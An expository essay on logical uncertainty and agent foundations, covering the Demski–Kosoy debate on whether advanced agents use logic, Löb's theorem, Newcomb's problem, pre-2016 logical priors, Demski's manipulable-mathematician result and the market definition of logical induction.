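# Logical induction, quasi-Bayesianism and whether advanced agents must use logic

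## What it means for an agent to use logic

Whether a rational agent has to use logic is an open question in the theory of rational agency, which tries to describe mathematically how an ideal decision-maker would form beliefs and choose actions. Most of that theory rests on probability. The role of logic, the study of which sentences follow from which, is much less settled. In September 2019 the researcher Abram Demski asked whether sufficiently advanced agents use logic, continuing a discussion with another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, who disagreed with him on the answer.

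"Sufficiently advanced" is a deliberately loose phrase from the AI safety literature. *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, applies it to machine intelligences powerful enough to decide how large-scale events turn out, for instance because they can learn new domains or devise strategies that people did not foresee. However powerful such an agent is, it still has only finite time to think, and this limit is what matters for the question about logic.

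Someone who has not computed the 87,653rd decimal digit of π will probably put the chance that it is a 7 at about 1 in 10. That seems sensible, although nothing about the digit is random and anyone with a computer could find it in moments. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this digit to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. If you know what program a computer is running, you might still be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss you did not see. No amount of thinking will tell you how the coin fell. You might also be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, which you could work out by thinking alone but have not. This second kind of uncertainty, about a statement whose truth already follows from what the agent knows, is called *logical uncertainty*.

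Mathematicians routinely face logical uncertainty. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) observes that nobody has the resources to compute the 10^100th digit of π, yet people still give each possible value a probability of about 1 in 10, even though nobody has proved that the ten digits occur equally often in π. Yuan also notes that before anyone tests a large number N for divisors, 1/ln N is a reasonable probability that it is prime. For a number near 10^100, that is about 1 in 230.

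### Why an ideal Bayesian cannot be unsure of a digit

The standard model of rational belief has no room for any of this. A Bayesian agent starts with a *prior*, a probability for each hypothesis before the evidence comes in, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

Here h is a hypothesis, e is a piece of evidence, and the result is the *posterior*. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, with prior probability 1/2 for each, and one toss lands heads. A two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair coin does so with probability 1/2, so the probability that the coin is two-headed rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

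*Peano arithmetic* is the usual formal system for the natural numbers. Its axioms cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and induction, which says that if something holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every natural number. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule, so a program can check it mechanically. Sentences about numbers can encode sentences about programs, and whenever a program halts with some output, Peano arithmetic proves that it does. Since a program can compute the digits of π, Peano arithmetic either proves that the 87,653rd digit is a 7 or proves that it is not.

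Yuan lists three rules that a coherent assignment of probabilities to such sentences obeys: a tautology has probability 1, equivalent sentences have equal probabilities, and the probability of A is the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A and not B". Once an agent accepts the axioms of arithmetic, every theorem is equivalent to a tautology, so every theorem must have probability 1. Garrabrant and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a shorter argument. If A implies B, the laws of probability require B to be at least as probable as A. If the digit is in fact a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applied to the denial requires a probability of 0, so a perfect Bayesian cannot assign 1 in 10 in either case.

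This built-in assumption, that an agent gives probability 1 to every logical consequence of its beliefs, is called *logical omniscience*. The statistician I. J. Good had noticed the problem by 1950. An obvious fix is to enforce the rule about implications only after someone has proved the implication. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, object that this leaves out the interesting part, which is what the probabilities should be before a proof is found.

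This problem also arises outside mathematics. Bayes' rule needs P(e | h), the probability that a hypothesis gives to the evidence. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent that has not worked out what a hypothesis predicts cannot know how much credit to give it when the evidence arrives. For example, a physicist who has the right equations but no time to solve them cannot tell how well an observation supports them.

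Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti gave a well-known argument for keeping the probability rules, based on bets. In this argument, an agent's probability for a sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. An agent that prices both A and "not A" at 60 cents will pay $1.20 for a pair of tickets that pays exactly $1. A set of bets with a guaranteed loss is called a *Dutch book*, and an agent whose prices obey the probability rules is safe from them.

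The same test applies to a digit of π that an agent has not computed. The agent is willing to buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7. A bookmaker who has computed the digit buys a ticket from the agent if it is a 7 and sells the agent one if it is not. The agent is certain to lose either way, but it could not have known this without computing the digit. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an agent immune to every Dutch book must know every consequence of its beliefs. At full strength, the betting argument therefore sets a standard that no finite reasoner can meet. Logical inductors, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, have to withstand only betting strategies that a computer can carry out quickly.

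### Three claims in one sentence

"Advanced agents use logic" can mean three things. The first, *logic inside the agent*, is that the agent's own algorithm works with sentences and proofs. The second, *respecting logic*, is that the agent moves a sentence's probability to 1 when the sentence is proved and to 0 when it is refuted, however its algorithm works. The third, *logic in the theory*, is that a good theory of rational agents has to mention logic, whether or not the agents use it.

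These differ even in a very simple case, such as a machine that only quotes prices on claims about the digits of π.

Suppose the machine contains a theorem prover, which correctly derives that the 87,653rd digit is a 7, but a wiring fault keeps the result from reaching the part that sets prices. The machine still quotes 10 cents, so it does not respect logic even though it has a theorem prover inside. An accountant's record of its losses might be enough to explain what is wrong with it.

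We could replace the prover with a network of numerical weights tuned by trial and error to make money. An outside proof checker sends the network one signal when it verifies a proof of a claim and another when it verifies a refutation. The network has learned to quote a price of a dollar after the first signal and zero after the second. It respects logic even though no part of it stores a sentence or applies a rule of inference, and a theory of its average winnings might again be enough.

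Finally, suppose the machine quotes 10 cents on every claim of this kind forever, regardless of what has been proved. It neither contains logic nor respects it. Logic would still belong in the theory if a proper explanation of why 10 cents is a good price before the digit is derived and a bad price afterwards has to mention derivations. Most of the disagreement between Demski and Kosoy is about whether it does.

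People have long confused describing a thing logically with the thing's being logical. In *Must Machines Be Logical?*, a page of *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky recalls that Edgar Allan Poe thought a certain chess-playing "machine" must be a fraud because it sometimes lost, and a real machine would be perfectly logical. Minsky replies that logical language can describe illogical reasoning. Likewise, logic's usefulness in a theory of agents is no evidence that agents use it, nor is its absence from an agent evidence that the theory can do without it.

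Demski works in agent foundations, which tries to clarify basic concepts such as agency, optimization and trust. In 2019 he was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He left after it closed its agent foundations team, according to his *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, and *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research training programme MATS, lists him as independent. Kosoy's author page, *Vanessa Kosoy*, lists her as research lead at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), director of AI research at ALTER and a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel. According to her *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, CORAL aims to develop a mathematical theory of agents that could support formal proofs about AI alignment methods.

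Demski thinks reasoning about mathematics and computation is part of intelligence, so a theory of rational agents that omits it is incomplete. Kosoy thinks the theory should consist of guarantees about how well an agent performs, and that agents whose hypotheses only partly describe the world can meet those guarantees without formal logic.

### Learning, regret and realizability

Kosoy's guarantees come from *reinforcement learning*, the study of agents that learn from the results of their own actions. At each step the agent acts and then receives an observation. A *policy* specifies the agent's next action, or the probabilities of its possible actions, after each possible history of actions and observations. An *environment* specifies the probabilities of the next observation, given the actions and observations so far. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*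 gives the example of a bird in front of three levers, each of which sometimes releases seeds. The bird has to divide its steps between trying levers and using the one that looks best.

*Regret* measures how well it manages. For a policy π in an environment μ, with L the total loss,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\mu}[L] - \min_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_{\pi',\mu}[L]$$

A policy's regret in an environment is its expected loss minus the expected loss of the best policy for that environment, the one a bird would follow if it already knew the environment. If the levers release seeds 80, 50 and 30 per cent of the time, a bird that never leaves the worst lever falls behind by half a helping of seeds per step on average. A *regret bound* is a proved limit on how large the regret can get. Given a prior over environments, the *Bayesian regret* is the average of the regrets in each environment,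 weighted by the environments' prior probabilities.

Some situations allow no good bound. Suppose that in one environment, going left on the first move leads to heaven forever and going right leads to hell forever, while in another the directions are swapped. If the agent gives the first environment probability 0.4 and the second 0.6, its best move is to go right, but it still faces a 0.4 chance of maximum loss that nothing it learns later can reverse. Learning theorists call such irreversible mistakes *traps*, and their guarantees generally apply only to environments without traps.

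Reinforcement learners are broadly either *model-free* or *model-based*. A model-free learner repeats the ways of acting that have earned the most reward, and isn't required to predict anything. A model-based learner learns how its environment works and uses that knowledge to plan. Suppose a bird gets rewards by stepping on levers. A lever always gives a reward if the bird last stepped on a different one, and gives a reward half the time otherwise. A model-free bird may happen to alternate between levers and keep doing so because it is rewarded. A model-based bird could work out the rule by watching another bird, before touching a lever itself. The boundary is blurry because a successful model-free strategy may contain an implicit model.

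Most regret bounds assume *realizability*, which means that the agent gives the true environment a positive prior probability. Bayesian prediction has a bound that doesn't need this assumption. Demski and Garrabrant explain that the agent's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis h with prior probability P(h) by at most log(1/P(h)), where loss is measured by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A hypothesis with a prior of 1/1024 can therefore outperform the agent by at most 10 bits, regardless of the true environment or the length of the sequence. But without realizability, the posterior can oscillate forever, and estimates of even a simple average can be arbitrarily far off.

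The problem is worse when an agent has to act. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent with two actions, one of which always incurs more loss than the other. The agent's hypothesis class contains only environments in which each observation depends only on the action just taken. It takes the worse action as long as the observations alternate perfectly (0, 1, 0, 1), then switches permanently to the better one when the pattern first breaks. If the observations are fair coin tosses, the pattern soon breaks, and the agent takes the worse action about twice on average. Its regret is tiny in every environment in its hypothesis class, but in a world where the observations always alternate, it takes the worse action forever. The example is contrived, as the paper acknowledges, but it shows that low regret inside the class does not guarantee sensible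 behaviour outside it.

An agent cannot ensure that its hypotheses include the true one by adding more of them. The agent is part of the world, so a true hypothesis would have to contain a complete model of the agent. An agent with such a model could look up what it was going to do and do the opposite, which would make the model wrong. Kosoy instead lets a hypothesis describe some properties of the environment and leave the rest unspecified.

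### Löb's theorem and the five-dollar bill

Agents that do reason by proof run into a difficulty of their own, which comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Take any sentence P. If a system such as Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then it already proves P. With □X for "X is provable", Demski and Garrabrant write it as

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

By Löb's theorem, even a sound system can prove "if this sentence is provable in the system, then it is true" only for sentences it also proves. A system that proved this for every sentence would prove every sentence, including false ones.

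Demski and Garrabrant give an example in which an agent that decides by searching for proofs takes a $5 bill when it could take a $10 bill. The agent knows its own program. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. Let P be the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". If P were provable, the agent, given enough time, would find the proof and take the 5. P would then be true. Its first half is plainly right, and its second half would be true because the agent does not take the 10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent's proof system can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, it then proves P, and the agent finds the proof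 and takes the $5.

The outcome depends partly on how the agent searches for proofs. In this version, an agent that looks for the shortest proofs first and takes whichever bill the proof favours gets the $10. Demski and Garrabrant reply that misleading proofs can also be short, and that the agent ends up acting on them once the world is harder to predict. They do not expect anyone to build such an agent. They present the case as a sign that nobody has a satisfactory account of what it means to consider an action one will not take, so the argument is about logic in the theory.

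### Newcomb's problem

The same puzzle arises when something else can predict the agent. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a being that later writers usually call Omega sets out two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if Omega predicted the agent would take only the opaque box, and nothing if Omega predicted the agent would take both. Omega fills the boxes before the agent chooses.

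| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes, recommends taking both boxes because their contents are already fixed and taking both pays $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds. Evidential decision theory, which considers what an action indicates, recommends taking only the opaque box as long as Omega is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. With a near-perfect Omega, agents who take one box get about $1 million, while agents who take both get about $1,000.

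If Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent's program, the prediction and the choice are two outputs of one computation. They agree without any signal passing between them, just as two correct calculations of the same digit of π agree. Demski and Garrabrant therefore describe the problem as a question of how far an agent should treat its copies as under its "logical control".

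## Assigning probabilities to unproven mathematics before 2016

An agent facing Newcomb's problem has to consider what happens if its program outputs "one box" or "both boxes". The program is deterministic, so one of these outputs is logically impossible, but the agent does not know which until it decides. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) describes the same difficulty for two copies of an AI system that must each choose whether to cooperate with the other. Soares concludes that an agent probably needs a way to assign probabilities to logical sentences before it can reason well about choices it will not make. Statisticians and philosophers had been trying to define such probabilities since the mid-twentieth century, and each gave up a different part of the standard theory of probability.

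### Learning from thought alone

I. J. Good allowed a person's probabilities to change through thinking alone, without new evidence. He called such probabilities evolving, and later dynamic, and one of his examples was chess. The rules and the position on the board already determine whether White can force a win, but a player might put the probability at 60 per cent, then think further, find a good reply for Black and lower it to 30 per cent. Good had no general rule for how much a piece of thinking should change a probability.

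Leonard Savage, whose axioms are a standard foundation for Bayesian decision theory, conceded in 1967 that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Ian Hacking addressed the problem the same year in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. A person can know p, know that p implies q, and still not know q, because they have never connected the two. Hacking therefore replaced logical possibility with what the person regards as possible. On his account, only the implications a person has recognised constrain their probabilities, and working out a proof can change those probabilities.

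Hacking's rules are realistic, but they permit too much. Under these rules, someone who knows that the 87,653rd digit of π is one of ten digits must give the ten possibilities probabilities that add up to 1, but may still give 7 a probability of 9/10. Garrabrant and colleagues later criticized enforcing only proven implications, and their criticism applies fully to Hacking's rules.

Daniel Garber came to the subject from the philosophy of science. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than fifty years, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory. But if the evidence e is already certain, P(e) = 1 and Bayes' rule gives P(h | e) = P(h) for any hypothesis h, so e cannot support anything. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Garber replied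 that the support came from Einstein's discovery that the theory entails the orbit.

Garber let an agent learn this by adding sentences of the form "h entails e" to its language and treating each as a single unit with no internal structure. The ordinary conditional "if h, then e" would not work, because it is already certain once e is certain. Suppose a physicist gives the theory a probability of 0.2, and thinks the chance that it entails the orbit is 0.6 if the theory is true and 0.15 if it is false. Deriving the orbit then raises the theory's probability to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.12), or 0.5. Garber proved that an agent can obey the probability rules while remaining unsure of such entailments. His agent is still omniscient about *propositional logic*, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". The proof also shows only that learning an entailment can raise a theory's probability, and does not justify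 the physicist's starting values of 0.6 and 0.15.

Haim Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) restricts the set of sentences instead. As Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) summarises it, an agent assigns probabilities only to a finite set of sentences, and these must be consistent only with deductions whose steps are all in the set. One of Gaifman's examples is the seventeenth-century mathematician Marin Mersenne, who believed that 2^67 − 1 is prime. Frank Nelson Cole found its factors in 1903, which showed that the belief contradicted what Mersenne knew about multiplication. If Mersenne's set includes the claim but not the long multiplication that refutes it, he can give the claim a probability of 0.9 without breaking Gaifman's rules. If the multiplication is added, he has to change his mind. A drawback is that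 the agent has no probability for any sentence outside the set.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, describe the problem as a challenge from Savage to represent uncertainty in a way that allows learning from "mere thinking". One strategy they list is to stop requiring probabilities for every logical combination of the sentences an agent considers, as Gaifman did. Another comes from Good, who imagined a statistician whose assistant, the "Statistician's Stooge", withholds part of the evidence. The statistician can then be unsure and still coherent, but no longer uses all the available evidence. Seidenfeld and colleagues prefer to accept that a finite reasoner is incoherent and measure how incoherent it is.

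### Priors over whole theories

In a 2012 paper, Demski sought a prior over every sentence of first-order logic, the language in which logicians usually state Peano arithmetic. He first considered adapting Solomonoff induction, which predicts a sequence of bits by averaging over all the programs that might have produced it. One could number the sentences and let the nth bit record whether sentence n is true. But Solomonoff induction doesn't take into account what the bits stand for, so even given that a sentence is true, it would still assign some probability to the sentence's negation.

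Demski instead builds a theory at random, one sentence at a time. A simple random grammar produces a candidate sentence. The process discards the candidate if it contradicts the sentences already in the theory, and otherwise adds it. The process never stops, and the probability of a sentence is the chance that it is ever added. For example, suppose the grammar produces A with probability 0.02 and "not A" with probability 0.01, and no other sentence it produces is logically related to A. Whichever comes up first excludes the other, so A has probability 0.02/(0.02 + 0.01), or 2/3.

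These probabilities obey the usual rules. A provable sentence never contradicts a consistent list, so it is eventually added and has probability 1. If A implies B, then once A is in the list, nothing that rules out B can be added, so B is eventually added too. B is therefore at least as probable as A.

The process cannot be run exactly as defined, because nobody can be sure that a growing list of sentences is consistent. Demski gives a program that looks for contradictions for a limited time, removes the sentences that cause them, and continues until either A or "not A" appears. It then starts again with a longer time limit. The share of runs that end in A approaches A's true probability, but there is no way to tell from the program how close it is at any stage. If a proof is too long to find within the current limit, the program treats the theorem like any other conjecture, and a general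 claim tends to become more probable as its instances are verified. Demski hoped this might resemble how mathematicians treat conjectures.

He also named a weakness, which is that a general claim's probability need not approach 1 as an agent sees more and more instances of it. Soares adds that an agent with this prior can never take the axioms of arithmetic as given. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many induction axioms, one for each property its language can express, and the random process treats them independently, so the chance that all of them appear is 0. An agent cannot use Bayes' rule to update on an event of probability 0.

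Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, asked which priors allow an agent to learn general laws. They worked in higher-order logic, which can make statements about all properties as well as all objects, so that induction becomes a single sentence. One of their requirements goes back to a 1964 paper by Gaifman:

$$P(\forall n\, S(n)) = \lim_{n\to\infty} P(S(0)\wedge S(1)\wedge\dots\wedge S(n))$$

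The probability that S holds of every number is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that it holds of the first n numbers. If the general law has a positive prior, confirming enough instances will bring its probability as close to 1 as one likes. Another requirement, which Hutter and colleagues call the strong Cournot principle, is that every consistent sentence has a positive probability, since no amount of evidence can raise a probability from 0.

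The two requirements conflict, for example in Peano arithmetic. That theory cannot prove its own consistency, so "some number encodes a proof of a contradiction" is compatible with its axioms. The strong Cournot principle therefore requires that sentence to have positive probability. But Peano arithmetic proves of each particular number that the number encodes no such proof, so an agent that accepts the axioms and meets Gaifman's condition must give the sentence probability 0. Hutter and colleagues prove that some priors satisfy Gaifman's condition and a weakened form of Cournot's principle.

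### Why no program can compute a coherent prior

An existence proof does not give a machine a way to calculate the probabilities. Suppose a program could calculate, to any desired accuracy, a prior that obeys all the probability rules for Peano arithmetic. The prior would assign 1 to theorems and 0 to refutable sentences. We could then build a program D that calculates a sentence's probability to within 1/4 and outputs "yes" if the result exceeds 1/2 and "no" otherwise. D would always halt, and it would output "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every refutable sentence. For a sentence that the axioms do not settle, either output would be acceptable.

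No such D can exist. If it did, we could write a program Q that runs D on the sentence "Q outputs 1", then outputs 0 if D outputs "yes" and 1 if D outputs "no". (A standard construction lets a program refer to its own code.) Peano arithmetic proves what any halting program outputs, so it would refute the sentence if D accepted it and prove the sentence if D rejected it. D fails in both cases, so no program can calculate the prior.

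An agent that runs on a computer can still obey the rules of propositional logic, which a machine can check by trying every combination of true and false. It could then learn the rest of mathematics by updating on theorems as someone proves them. This looks like a natural way to keep Bayes' rule without requiring logical omniscience.

### The selective prover

Demski showed in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016) that such an agent is open to manipulation. For example, a mathematician might give A and B a probability of 1/2 each and regard them as independent, so that each of the four possible cases has probability 1/4. A proof of "A implies B" rules out the case where A is true and B is false, and a proof of "B implies A" rules out the one where B is true and A is false.

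| Case | Before any proof | After a proof of "A implies B" | After a proof of "B implies A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A, not B | 1/4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| B, not A | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Probability of A | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

A prover who wants the mathematician to doubt A can therefore show them a proof that A implies B, and one who wants them to believe A can show them a proof that B implies A. Both proofs may be sound. Demski compares the effect with the Banach–Tarski paradox, which shows that the axiom of choice lets one cut a ball into a few pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Learning of this strange consequence may make someone less confident in the axiom.

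The general rule for the odds on A is

$$\frac{P(A \mid A\to B)}{P(\neg A \mid A\to B)} = P(B \mid A)\,\frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}$$

If a mathematician thinks B is at most 50 per cent likely given A, a proof that A implies B at least halves their odds on A. After ten such proofs about ten independent sentences, odds that started at 1 to 1 are at most 1 to 1,024.

The prover never runs out of suitable sentences. To lower the odds on A, the prover can use any theorem B that the mathematician has not yet recognised, because "A implies B" is then a theorem whatever A is. Some theorem B always has P(B | A) of at most 1/2. Otherwise, a program could separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by checking whether P(B | A) exceeds 1/2, which no program can do. To raise the odds on A, the prover uses a refutable sentence C, which makes "C implies A" a theorem. The prover can alternate between the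 two methods forever, so the mathematician's probability for A never settles.

This version of the argument, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, assumes only that the mathematician's probabilities are computable and obey propositional logic, and that no theorem has probability 0. Demski's own version, in which the mathematician updates on the fact that B is provable instead of on B, reaches the same conclusion for a large class of sentences. The problem also affects sentences that can be settled, so the mathematician can be almost certain of a claim just before someone refutes it.

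A hostile prover is a somewhat artificial threat, and Demski worried more that mathematicians who choose which proofs to look for might mislead themselves. An obvious defence is to account for how the proofs were selected. Someone who sees only red balls from a pit learns little about the pit if they know that the red ones are being picked out. Demski had no good way to model this. In May 2016, in *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, he sketched an argument that manipulation is fairly easy and doesn't require proofs powerful enough to halve the odds each time, which rules out some of these defences.

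Giving up Bayesian updating would also have a drawback, because an agent that responded to proofs in some other way would have a reason to rewrite itself. An agent that plans for the possibility of a proof would want its later self to carry out the plan, which is why Demski had wanted Bayesian updating. His result showed a conflict between this kind of consistency and resistance to manipulation, and by June 2016, in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, he doubted the assumptions that had led him to his model of belief.

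### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat later found a Bayesian prior whose probabilities a prover cannot push arbitrarily far. Demski presented it in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018). It reuses the 2012 random process, drawing sentences from a fixed distribution that gives each sentence S a positive probability μ(S). However, a sentence is discarded only if it contradicts the earlier ones by propositional logic, a condition that a computer can check.

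Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the order of the sentences as the order in which the mathematician learns them. When a proof of "A implies B" arrives first, the mathematician updates on "the first sentence drawn was 'A implies B'", which is more specific than "A implies B". As long as nothing so far contradicts A, the next sentence might be A itself. The chance of that is at least μ(A), because discarding other sentences only leaves more room for A. The same goes for "not A", so until one of them is settled,

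$$\mu(A) \le P(A) \le 1 - \mu(\neg A)$$

With the toy figures of 0.02 and 0.01, no sequence of proofs can take the probability of A below 2 per cent or above 99 per cent. The probabilities also converge, and their limit depends only on which sentences the mathematician eventually learns, not on their order. If these include every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the limit is coherent over all of arithmetic. This is consistent with the argument about D and Q, because a program can calculate the probabilities at each stage without being able to calculate their limit.

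The bound gives most sentences little protection. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn presentation of the result, pointed out in a comment that the values of μ must add up to 1. At most 99 sentences can therefore have a μ above 0.01. For all the others, the bound allows the probability to swing between 1 and 99 per cent.

Another comment there calls the method "a bit cheaty". The mathematician always expects the next sentence to come from the same fixed distribution, however one-sided the prover's choices have been, and so never learns how the prover chooses. Checking a set of sentences for propositional consistency can take time that grows exponentially with the set's size, and the prior gives some probability to combinations whose contradictions propositional logic cannot detect. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018)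 tries to build in stronger constraints.

### Why MIRI studied theorem provers

Some of MIRI's work in these years modelled an agent as a program that searches for proofs. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain the interest in such idealised models by analogy with chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal chess program that searches the whole tree of possible moves and replies. The tree is far too large for anyone to run the program, but it is hard to justify trusting a practical chess heuristic without knowing about trees and backtracking. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a comparable account of general reasoning before anyone had to rely on a machine that reasoned better than people.

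Proof was a convenient stand-in for reliable reasoning. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, writes that mathematicians already had many tools for handling logical sentences, and that logic was their main way to express claims like "this program outputs 7". He was happy to switch to better tools once someone found them.

Treating agents as theorem provers also made one difficulty precise, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose an agent acts only after proving that its action is safe, and is considering building a successor that follows the same rule. It cannot foresee everything the successor will do, particularly if the successor is smarter. It would like to reason that the successor will do only what it has proved safe, and that whatever the successor proves is true. But if both use the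 same proof system, the agent would have to prove within that system that whatever the system proves is true, which Löb's theorem rules out. The agent can prove this about a weaker system and build a successor that uses it, but that successor would then have to build one with a weaker system still.

The agent has the same trouble with its future self. If it cannot conclude that its later choices will be good, it may see no reason to refuse $10 in exchange for shutting down permanently.

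In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess three MIRI papers while it considered a grant. One reviewer doubted that this kind of problem would matter, because they expected agents to be "heuristic reasoners, which use logic when useful". Another thought that probabilistic reasoners would avoid the problem if they judged their own reliability by the kinds of evidence people use.

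Soares agreed with much of this. He wrote that practical advanced AI systems will almost certainly not be based on logic, and that the systems he had in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more than humans do. He was defending the use of logic in the theory of such systems. He argued that real agents will use heuristics, but that a heuristic probably won't work well if it approximates a method that would not work. A program can be built to do the opposite of what another predicts, as Q does to D, even when the systems involved don't use logic.

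This reply assumes that a good heuristic approximates some ideal method, and that the ideal has the same defect as the theorem prover. Soares himself notes that people manage to trust themselves more or less, most of the time. Demski's selective prover supports Soares's case better than Löb's theorem does, because the mathematician in it doesn't have to prove anything, only to have computable probabilities and update them on what others prove.

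Critics of the tiling work had also argued that evolution produced people who can reason about their own reasoning without a formal theory of it, so AI developers would probably overcome the obstacle in the ordinary course of their work, if it mattered at all. Defenders answered that, by the same argument, the first logicians should not have formalised deduction, since people could already reason. They added that moving from proofs to probabilities weakened the impossibility result, but that nobody had yet described an agent that avoided the problem. They also warned that people might build powerful systems without understanding how those systems reason, which is a worry about safety more than about whether the systems would work.

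Another reviewer objected to guarantees that hold only in the limit of unlimited computing time, and wanted to know whether a given system behaves reasonably now. Soares thought this was worth studying but expected mainstream machine learning researchers to do it.

Two of the three papers under review were about logical uncertainty. *Inductive Coherence* gave a method for respecting known relations between sentences, so that the probabilities of claims the agent knows to be mutually exclusive never add up to more than 1. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* gave a method for picking up patterns, so that an agent that has seen enough digits of π considers 5 and 3 equally likely to appear at a distant position. Soares did not find either result compelling by itself, but he was interested that the simplest ways of achieving the two goals appeared to be incompatible.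 The attempt to combine them led to logical induction.

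## Logical induction, 2016

Garrabrant and colleagues combined the two goals in 2016 by treating an agent's probabilities as prices and requiring that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited money from them. They had collected seventeen properties that earlier writers wanted from a reasoner who is unsure about mathematics. Some of these conflict, so no algorithm could have them all. They designed their algorithm to have two of them: a computer can run it, and efficient strategies cannot exploit it. They proved that ten others follow from these, including the two goals they had combined.

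### A market in sentences

The setting is an imaginary market that opens once a day. A *deductive process* supplies it with proved sentences, in finite sets that a program can generate and that never lose a member:

$$D_1 \subseteq D_2 \subseteq D_3 \subseteq \dots$$

In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. As n grows, Dₙ resembles a public database to which mathematicians add machine-checked proofs.

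Each day the market quotes a *price* between 0 and 1 for every sentence. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the price is 0.80, anyone can buy or sell a share for 80 cents. As in Ramsey and de Finetti's argument, the price stands for the agent's probability. In the algorithm, only finitely many sentences have a price above zero each day, so the day's prices fit in a finite list. This list separates what the agent already believes from what it could work out. For example, most people know that 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count to tell whether the sum of a long string of ones is even.

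A *trader* is a betting strategy that produces an order for each day. The order specifies how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, depending on the prices up to and including that day's. A program has to write the order for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as 5n³. The order must also respond continuously to prices, so a tiny change in price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale.

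One simple trader compares the prices of A and "not not A". If A costs 30 cents and "not not A" costs 40, the trader buys a tenth of a share of A for 3 cents and sells a tenth of a share of "not not A" for 4. The payoffs cancel out whether A is true or false, so the trader gains a cent without estimating how likely A is.

Most shares have no settled value when a trader buys them, so the definition values them in every plausible world. A *world* labels every sentence true or false. It is *plausible* on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and obeys the truth tables for "and", "or", "not" and "if". Plausible worlds can contradict arithmetic in ways that no proof has yet exposed. Until the 87,653rd digit of π is derived, some plausible worlds make it a 7 and some make it a 3. Some may even make it both, if nothing in Dₙ rules this out.

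Let sᵢ(A) be the number of shares of A that the trader buys on day i, with sales counted as negative, and let Pᵢ(A) be the price. In a world W, where W(A) is 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false, the trader's net gain by day n is

$$V_n(W) = \sum_{i \le n} \sum_{A} s_i(A)\,\bigl(W(A) - P_i(A)\bigr)$$

The trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over every day and every world plausible on that day, have a lower bound but no upper bound. This means its possible losses never exceed some fixed sum, while its possible gains have no limit. In their 2017 summary, Garrabrant and colleagues describe such a trader as having finite risk tolerance.

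The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A market that meets it is a *logical inductor*.

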